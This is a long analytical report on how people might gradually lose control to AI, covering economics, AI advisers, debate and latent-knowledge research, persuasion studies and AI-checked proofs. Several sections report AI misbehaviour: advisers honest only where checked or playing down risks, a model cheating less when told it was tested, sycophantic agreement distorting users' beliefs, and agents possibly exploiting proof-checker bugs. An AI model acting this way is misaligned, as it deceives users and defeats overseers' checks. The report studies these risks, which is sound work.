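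### Would the owners of AI stay in control?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, agreed in 2025 that most people could lose their influence in this way, but not that everyone would. People who lose their wages can still own property. If nobody pays AI systems for their work, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may push wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

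He made a similar argument about the state. Only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI is aligned and warns them where events are heading, a group that small should be able to agree not to compete in ways that would lose them their power. He thought the likely result was an extreme concentration of power among a few people, unless AI is misaligned. He guessed that either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI was about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to aligned AI.

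Davidson called these rough notes and also tried to make the best case against them. He imagined a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies are split among several rival blocs, and people prefer AI that flatters them and adopt ideologies that excuse handing over control. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

The disagreement matters little to a barista, who loses influence either way. Drago and Laine are closer to Davidson on this point, since they expect today's power structures to freeze. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes the reasoning in an earlier version of Laine's essay: if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and nobody's share of total wealth changes.

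Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes the idea that owning capital keeps a group in power, using the landed aristocrats, whom Duvenaud also cites. They owned most of Europe's capital when industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been in an ideal position. But within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, even in countries that had no revolution.

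Millidge explains the aristocrats' loss partly by what they didn't know. As landowners, they knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant nearly all of the surplus. They had noticed the factories, but they didn't know what one would earn on the same field. The industrialist did, and so kept most of the gain. The aristocrats also struggled to tell which new companies to invest in and to supervise the managers of those they chose.

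Millidge argues that even a small leak adds up. If existing owners lose a fraction *l* of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, the share they keep after n rounds is

(1 − l)ⁿ

With a loss of 1 percent per round, they keep about 37 percent after 100 rounds. With a loss of 50 percent, which Millidge thinks may be closer to what happened historically, they keep less than 1 percent after seven rounds. If everyone earns the same return, as in Laine's argument, *l* is zero and their share never falls.

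Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the families who lost everything to conquest, land reform or revolution. A better objection is that the aristocrats lost their wealth and power to other people. For humanity to lose in the same way, AI systems would have to own property or control property that people owned only on paper.

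Whether they would do so depends on alignment. One commenter compared truly loyal AI to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats' share of industrialists and workers was devoted to making the aristocrats richer. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, if α is 1, an owner's expected payoff falls only from 97 to 90.5 when the owner's chance of being informed falls from 0.7 to 0.05. Davidson could therefore be right about owners who understand almost nothing about their AI. But those owners, like Critch's boards, would still need a reliable way to check that it was loyal, and the aristocrats' history shows the risk of trusting managers without being able to check them.

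### What each scenario depends on

The scenarios differ in what would prevent them:

| Scenario | Would full comprehension be enough? | Would lasting leverage be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Forster's failing Machine | Probably, while the faults were small | No, because the Machine wants nothing from anyone |
| Christiano's society that judges AI by its results | Possibly, if rival countries also agreed to slow down | No, because people would not know what to demand |
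| Critch's production web | No, because people understand it in the end and still can't stop it | Perhaps, because the companies would have to keep people alive |
| Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse | No, though an early warning would help | Largely, if people remained free to refuse |
| Davidson's concentration of power | No, because most people would understand it and still have nothing to bargain with | Yes, for most people |
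| Millidge's owners who lose out to what they own | Largely, because they could judge and supervise their investments | No, because industrialists needed the landowners' land and the landowners still lost |

Understanding matters most to people who still hold formal authority, while bargaining power matters most to people whose authority no longer works or who never had any. Societies contain both groups, and losing either understanding or bargaining power can lead to losing the other.

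Suppose the city's patrol contract is worth $100 million a year to the city and the vendor combined. Without a deal, the city's own planners could produce $20 million of value, and the vendor could earn $20 million elsewhere. If the two sides split the gain from a deal evenly, a standard assumption in bargaining theory, each ends up with $50 million. Then the last planners retire, and nobody at headquarters can draw up a patrol. Without a deal, the city would now get nothing, so the same rule gives it $40 million and the vendor $60 million. The city has lost leverage because it no longer knows how to plan patrols. People may not notice until the contract comes up for renewal, since the patrols haven't changed.

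Losing bargaining power can also lead to ignorance. A state that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to teach anyone how its systems work, and a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can keep its accounts secret, as Equatorial Guinea's did. By contrast, William III of England needed money from Parliament in the 1690s for a war against France. Parliament granted much of it only for short periods and set up a commission to examine how he was spending it.

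## Understanding the world through AI: remedy or source of the problem

AI-mediated understanding is the knowledge of a system that people get from an AI's explanation, summary or audit. It could restore some of the comprehension that automation removes. It could also leave people with explanations they can repeat but cannot check. For example, Parliament's commissioners could read William III's account books themselves, but people auditing a treasury run by AI would probably need another AI to tell them what the books contain.

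### The case for truthful advisers

Tom Davidson has doubts about gradual disempowerment largely because he thinks such AI advisers would warn leaders of their own disempowerment while they could still prevent it. He would extend the benefit to everyone by giving each citizen an AI that represents that person's political interests. He also thinks it helps that the process is slow, because people would have years to study it with much better AI than they have now, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can respond.

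Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could do better on every count, so it might be a grave mistake not to delegate to it. He compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. Delegation could then increase people's control, if control means reliably achieving one's goals, as Chin and colleagues define it. The narrower definition used here also requires that people can take the decision back, which a ten-year-old usually can't do.

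The argument holds only if AI advisers tell the truth even where nobody can check. Davidson expects that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this may well carry over to everything else. But in making the best case against his own view, he described AI that is reliable on verifiable questions and plays down long-term risks, because customers dislike bad news and developers find frank answers embarrassing. Such an adviser would do very well in tests, since testers can only score answers they can verify.

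A truthful warning wouldn't give a barista any leverage, because the café would still stop needing her once a machine could do her job.

### Executives with talking points

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes people losing their grasp of events despite having very good AI advisers and tutors. Chief executives mostly decide what to delegate, and they sound well informed because AI assistants write their talking points. Ordinary people are better educated than before, and powerful AI tutors explain the world to them. But people still learn at a human pace while the automated economy accelerates.

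In the small model of learning and growth, people who learned at a rate of 0.2 per period could explain a shrinking share of a system that grew at a rate of 0.25. AI tutors that doubled the learning rate to 0.4 would let people explain about 38 percent of the system in the long run. But if the same AI also doubled the system's growth rate to 0.5, that share would again fall toward zero despite the faster learning.

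It also matters which part of comprehension people get back. An executive with good talking points can explain the company's plans to a journalist but may be unable to judge whether the plans are working or predict what would happen if the company dropped one. Control depends more on those last two abilities. A board could test the executive by asking for a prediction made without an AI assistant and comparing it with what happens.

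Some of the advice in the story is accurate but still gives people a reason not to shut the machines down, such as the AI systems' good forecasts of what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. Even if one of the skeptical auditors is right about a problem it cannot demonstrate, people need some other reason to trust its report before they can act on it.

### Whom the adviser serves

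People often tell Kulveit that future AI will solve gradual disempowerment. He is tempted to reply that they want to keep humans in control by having humans do exactly what AI tells them, but he admits that this is a caricature. His serious objection is that the argument for truthful AI advisers tends to assume an AI that faithfully represents one person, as if it ran in that person's garage. In practice, the smarter an AI is, the more likely a powerful company or government built it. By the time superintelligent advisers exist, weaker AI will already have made those institutions less dependent on people, which will influence whom they build the advisers to serve.

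The city with the AI patrol planner could face a simple version of this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance the patrol contract hides a serious problem, and the council asks an AI assistant about it. A frank assistant raises the alarm in 90 percent of cases with a problem and 10 percent of cases without one. If it says all is well, the chance of a problem falls to about 1 percent. Now suppose the vendor supplies the assistant and has trained it to be tactful about the vendor's products, so that it raises the alarm in only 20 percent of the bad cases. If this assistant says all is well, the chance of a problem is still 9 percent. Both assistants use the same words, so the council cannot tell from the answer how much it has learned.

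### Getting a model to report what it knows

Who built the adviser would matter less if people could check that its answers match what it knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why this is hard to check. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief can fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The AI keeps track of everything in the vault, so it may well know that the diamond is gone, and the people want it to say so when they ask.

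The owners can train the AI only on cases where they know the answer. There, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe, so training rewards both equally. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, which is when the owners most need the truth.

Work on this problem assumes that a model represents what is true in a form that people can find and separate from its picture of what people believe. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched inside language models for a signal that behaves like truth, in the sense that the probabilities of a statement S and its negation add up to one:

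p(S) + p(not S) = 1

Without using any correct answers, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. But a signal that tracks a particular person's beliefs can satisfy the same equation.

Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a question, then used simple probes to read the models' internal activity. The best probe closed 89 percent of the gap between the models' performance with and without the name, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The models' internal activity therefore still encoded much of the knowledge missing from their answers. However, the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, whereas the owners in the diamond thought experiment don't know the right answer.

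A model might also be honest mainly when there are signs that it is being tested, much as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated less in one environment after being told that the environment was part of a benchmark.

### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge and rewarding the one the judge believes. Their proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting one. If that holds, a judge can settle questions far too large to investigate alone. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. An honest debater only has to point to one faulty claim at each level, so the judge examines only six claims.

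Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges answered correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without help. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could trust. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that debate helped on tasks of this kind, but gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on.

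Debate can also put an honest model in the same position as Christiano's skeptical auditors. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could build an argument so large that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was wrong but be unable to prove it to the judge. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem, as long as the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each smaller claim is. It is unclear whether arguments about an economy or a war meet that condition.

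### Models that teach

Debate gives the judge a verdict but may not improve the judge's understanding of the subject. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should instead teach people about itself. Most research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, inspects the model directly. In agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with someone, works out what that person knows and misunderstands, and tailors its explanations to them. The measure of success is how well the person understands the model afterward.

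One of their untested proposals is a model that has read the complete history of a software project, including the failed experiments, and tells developers about patterns they have overlooked. In another, researchers switch off parts of a model while asking it what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery.

The method assumes the model cooperates. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully, and they recommend inspection for high-stakes safety work. They think questioning a model while altering its internals could still catch some lies, because the model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. They describe the present as a window of opportunity, while models mostly cooperate and people can still understand most of what the models know.

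Evaluation is difficult because the person's replies are part of the method, so no two conversations are the same. People may also wrongly believe that they have understood. Kim and colleagues therefore want to measure success on a further task, such as whether developers fix faults faster. Such a measure matters for control because a model whose goal was to make people feel that they understood it would do well on any test based only on how they felt.

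### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Been Kim also worked on an experiment in which people learned superhuman knowledge from a machine. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's best players.

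The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero computes as it evaluates a position. Each concept was a direction in the space of these numbers that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from weaker alternatives. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves after being trained on examples of it. They then made chess puzzles from the remaining concepts.

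Each grandmaster solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
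| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Nobody took the second test without the lesson, so part of the gain could have come from easier puzzles or from learning what sort of move the researchers wanted. But the players' comments suggest real understanding. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a small pawn move. In one continuation, that pawn move made it worthwhile to give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster working on this position had played the natural bishop move instead, but after seeing the calculations explained what was clever about AlphaZero's choice. This player then solved two of the four new puzzles on that concept, having solved none before.

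Other lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but missed it in another puzzle on the same concept afterward. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies.

The study shows that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman system uses. It cannot show how much people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were teachable and the students were among the best chess players alive. Even after the lesson, the students got more than half of the answers wrong. Chess also has advantages that most fields lack. The rules don't change while people study, AlphaZero had no incentive to mislead anyone, and other programs can check whether a move is good. A city council learning from its patrol planner would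 have none of these advantages.

### Ordinary conversations with an adviser

Most people who learn about the world through AI do so in ordinary chats, without a researcher choosing what they learn. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

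They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. They call such distortion "situational disempowerment". It is milder than disempowerment as this report uses the term, since the person may lose no resources or rights. They rated each conversation's potential for such harm, and separately looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

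| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgments | The user leaves moral questions to the AI systematically | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

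Severe potential to distort beliefs is rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was also more common where answers are hard to check, appearing in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those about software. Programmers find out quickly when a program doesn't run, but someone who gets advice about whether a partner is manipulative may never learn if it was right.

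Users' beliefs were most often at risk because the AI enthusiastically agreed with what they already thought, for instance that the government was watching them. It rarely made things up. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but still above average where they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Users noticed when advice had led them to do something they regretted but not when it had misled them, so a company that judged its AI adviser by their ratings would have no reason to fix the second problem.

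Such ratings also influence training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On questions designed to invite this kind of deference, it neither favored nor penalized answers that could disempower the user. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the choice of which conversations to rate had changed.

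The study is itself an example of AI-mediated understanding. To protect privacy, Claude models screened, rated and summarized the conversations. The researchers compared some of the ratings with human ones, and over 95 percent were within one level on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard when the levels are none, mild, moderate and severe. They also found that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. They could check the models' work because they had some material that people could read and label themselves.

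### Persuasion

An AI adviser can be hazardous because it agrees with people too readily or because it sets out to change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

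This bears on Kulveit's question, because the company that trains a model controls the most effective of these methods, and users usually cannot see whether the company has used it. Users also cannot protect themselves simply by preferring advisers that give facts, since giving many facts made the models persuasive.

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with AI models affected voters' support for candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a conversation with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations before elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These people knew they were talking to an AI, and many would hear the other side soon afterward. The effect could be larger if everyone used the same AI adviser for years, or smaller if they came to distrust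 it.

AI's ability to persuade can also correct errors. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that a short conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model succeeded by answering each person's particular reasons with evidence, which few human advisers have the patience or knowledge to do. So a persuasive AI adviser can make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on what its makers and users ask it to do.

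### When mediation preserves control

A council could get nearly all its knowledge of the police through AI and still control them, but it would need at least one source that the AI cannot influence. The yearly survey of residents is one, if people rather than AI carry it out. A second AI helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. Two assistants built on the same model will tend to miss the same things, and two rival vendors may both prefer not to mention a problem that affects the whole industry.

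The council also needs claims that take less effort to check than the answer would take to find. The genuine quotations in Khan's debates were claims of this kind, and a machine-checked proof is the extreme case. Advice about where a patrol plan will lead in ten years can't be checked this easily, but the council can ask for predictions about next month that follow from the same reasoning and record how many come true. A good record would not prove that the adviser was right about the tenth year, since it might be truthful only where it expected a check.

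Finally, the council must be free to replace the adviser and to reject its advice. A contract that makes the vendor's assistant the only program able to read the patrol data removes that freedom, however honest the assistant is. Choice also protects people only if they choose well, and the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* give some reason to doubt that they do. Patients have a similar problem with doctors, who control the treatment and much of what patients understand about their illness. Sharma and colleagues point out that the medical profession responded with ethical training and principles that put patients' interests first. Advisers could have similar duties to their users, but someone who understood the advisers would have to enforce those duties against the companies that built them.

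### The November 2026 dispute

In late 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how far people should hand decisions to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke at Harvard in October against what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on November 18.

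A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". The usual example is self-driving cars. The argument is that people should drive much less once these cars are clearly safer than human drivers. But Mills noted that Amodei had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

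Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favors. Axios stood by its report.

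Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both argued for keeping people in charge. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but argued that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disagreed and thought that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders supported the accusation he had denied.

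Amodei's distinction matters for legitimacy, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone crossing the line he draws. The city handed over patrol planning, then staff rosters, then emergency dispatch, each as a separate task, and nobody proposed that AI should govern the police. Whether the council still governs them depends on what it can find out and change, and a rule against AI government doesn't address that.

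The rivals' position has the same gap. A minister who signs what an AI has drafted, and defends it with talking points that an AI has written, is formally in charge. Altman seems to recognize the problem. Castro quotes his warning to the United Nations Security Council that AI could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Both companies' leaders have suggested limits that bear on the problem more directly. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build the next generation of AI, because capabilities could otherwise advance faster than people can adapt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Either limit would slow the growth that outpaces learning in the small model, but a company that adopted one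 alone would lose some of its lead. Critch's boards face the same difficulty when they consider bringing back their meetings.

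## Where people already depend on AI work they do not understand

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof that no person had read in full. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and it produces far more text there than the engineers could read. Years earlier, governments used much simpler programs whose decisions officials could not explain. People in all three fields gave up some understanding of the work they relied on, but not all of them lost control of it.

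### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a set that mathematicians already understand, lies on the line with real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was a four-page note but no paper. The proof existed only as 17 million lines of source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. At 50 lines to a page, that is 340,000 pages, which would take someone reading a page a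 minute, 40 hours a week, a little under three years.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof after a certification that took one day. They could do this without understanding the proof because a proof checker verifies each step mechanically.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. This checking doesn't require understanding what a prime number is, just as a child can check a finished sudoku that took an adult all evening to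 solve.

To know whether the theorem is true, a reader therefore has to trust the kernel and read the theorem's statement, but can ignore the 17 million lines of proof. Those lines could be clumsy, or written by a deceptive AI, and it wouldn't matter as long as every step passed the kernel's check. Most expert advice is different, because people have to judge it partly by whether they trust the expert.

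The kernel is itself a program and can have faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. Still, he spent part of his leave that summer on con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

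That checker was ready just in time for Alpöge's proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. They used con-leche as well as Lean's own kernel and several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which compiled all 175,187 files and then ran almost 1.5 million declarations through a second kernel.

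Rubinstein ran that check with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although Claude had helped to find the proof. The result doesn't depend on trusting Claude, because Rubinstein published the scripts and other people, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, got the same result on their own machines. An AI agent could have faked one log file, but not the output of checkers running on computers it never used.

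### What the checker cannot check

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a certain statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the one people care about. A small mistake can make a statement worthless. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function with a real part between 0 and 1 lies on a particular line. If someone accidentally wrote "less than 0 and greater than 1" instead, no number would satisfy both conditions. The statement would be true simply because it applied to no zeros, and Lean would accept a proof a few lines long.

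Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the statements in Alpöge's release clause by clause. The one about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, where specialists had already reviewed it. Three more, which extend the result to a family of related functions, were new. In two of these, a "less than" sign excludes genuine zeros that do not lie on the line, so "less than or equal to" would have made the statement false. People can find this kind of error because they have to read only about twenty lines, rather than 17 million.

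Readers still have to check what the Lean code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and around 45 percent of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. A passage from the post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, though a reader might assume it did.

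The checker also does not explain why the theorem is true. In terms of the three parts of comprehension, mathematicians could judge the result on the first day but could not explain it, and they had lost some foresight. Someone who understands why a proof works can often guess which other problems the same idea will solve, but knowing only that the proof is correct does not help with that.

### How people got some of the understanding back

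Within a week, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the short version after five hours of computing. Sernau also posted a "readable edition" about four times as long as the compact one, which shows that shortening a proof does not necessarily make it clearer.

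Rubinstein had meanwhile begun a guide for human readers, written with Claude and two other AI models. By November 22, two days after the announcement, it ran to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some supporting estimates, and it reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so it gives readers an outline of the argument without the hardest parts, and they rely on the Lean code for assurance that the theorem holds. This is a favorable case of AI-mediated understanding, because readers can compare the guide's claims with a proof that a machine has already checked.

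Researchers recovered much more, and faster, in a case from the month before. It concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to find out whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero.

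In late October 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof refuting this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm. Leaving out smaller factors, it is 2 raised to a power that grows like

n × (log log n / √log n)

The expression in brackets shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, and the hypothesis is false. But the expression shrinks so slowly that, ignoring constants, it is still about half as large at 10¹⁰⁰ variables as at 1,000. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the result has changed theorists' beliefs more than it has changed practical computing.

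Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as false. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same week. On the preprint site Hexagon, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labelled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", the second of which no journal would have asked for a few years earlier.

Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof. Both gave up the best possible running time for an argument people could follow, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was an even simpler refutation by the end of November. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis and would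 help explain why it fails.

This case probably differed from the Riemann case partly because OpenAI published a paper as well as code, which gave people an argument to simplify. The argument may also just have been easier. In both cases, though, people established that the result was right before they worked out why, whereas mathematicians used to have to understand why a result was right to be sure that it was.

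Mathematicians do not seem to have lost any control in these weeks. They could still reject a false proof, ignore a true one and choose which problems to give the machines. Many other results had relied on the hypothesis, and theorists now know which ones to re-examine. Over a longer period, mathematicians could lose their say in where the field goes next, because choosing good problems takes foresight and no proof-checking kernel can check whether a problem was worth solving.

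### Asking authors to explain themselves

*Explaining the New Policies*, from the organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the reasons for studying them. People who write such papers could not answer basic questions after a talk or describe the natural next steps. This worried the organizers even if the papers were correct, because researchers also attend a conference to learn from each other, and they can't learn from a speaker who doesn't know the subject.

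Every paper for the STOC 2027 conference needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk on camera, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but if they do and the talk is poor, they may reject the paper for that reason alone, without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a correct and important theorem can be rejected because none of its authors can explain it.

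STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the 99 committee members divided up the videos, at 25 minutes each, every member would spend about seven hours watching, which is manageable. However, the videos are a weak test of understanding. An author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question, which is how a conference audience finds out that a speaker does not understand the work. The organizers call the rules experiments, and a short live interview would be the obvious next experiment.

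### More output than anyone can read

Software engineers also have automatic checks, but theirs are much less exact. A test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the output with what somebody expected. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input or miss a requirement that nobody thought of.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In January 2026 a spokesperson for Anthropic said AI wrote between 70 and 90 percent of the company's code. That October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio in the company's research organization was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report. Engineers were submitting about five times as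 many code changes as they had the previous December.

Wilmers and colleagues also worked out how long people would need just to read what their agents produced. They counted the tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates, took each as three-quarters of a word, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

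| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The last figure corresponds to more than six million words per person per week. An engineer who spent 40 hours a week just reading would get through less than a tenth of that.

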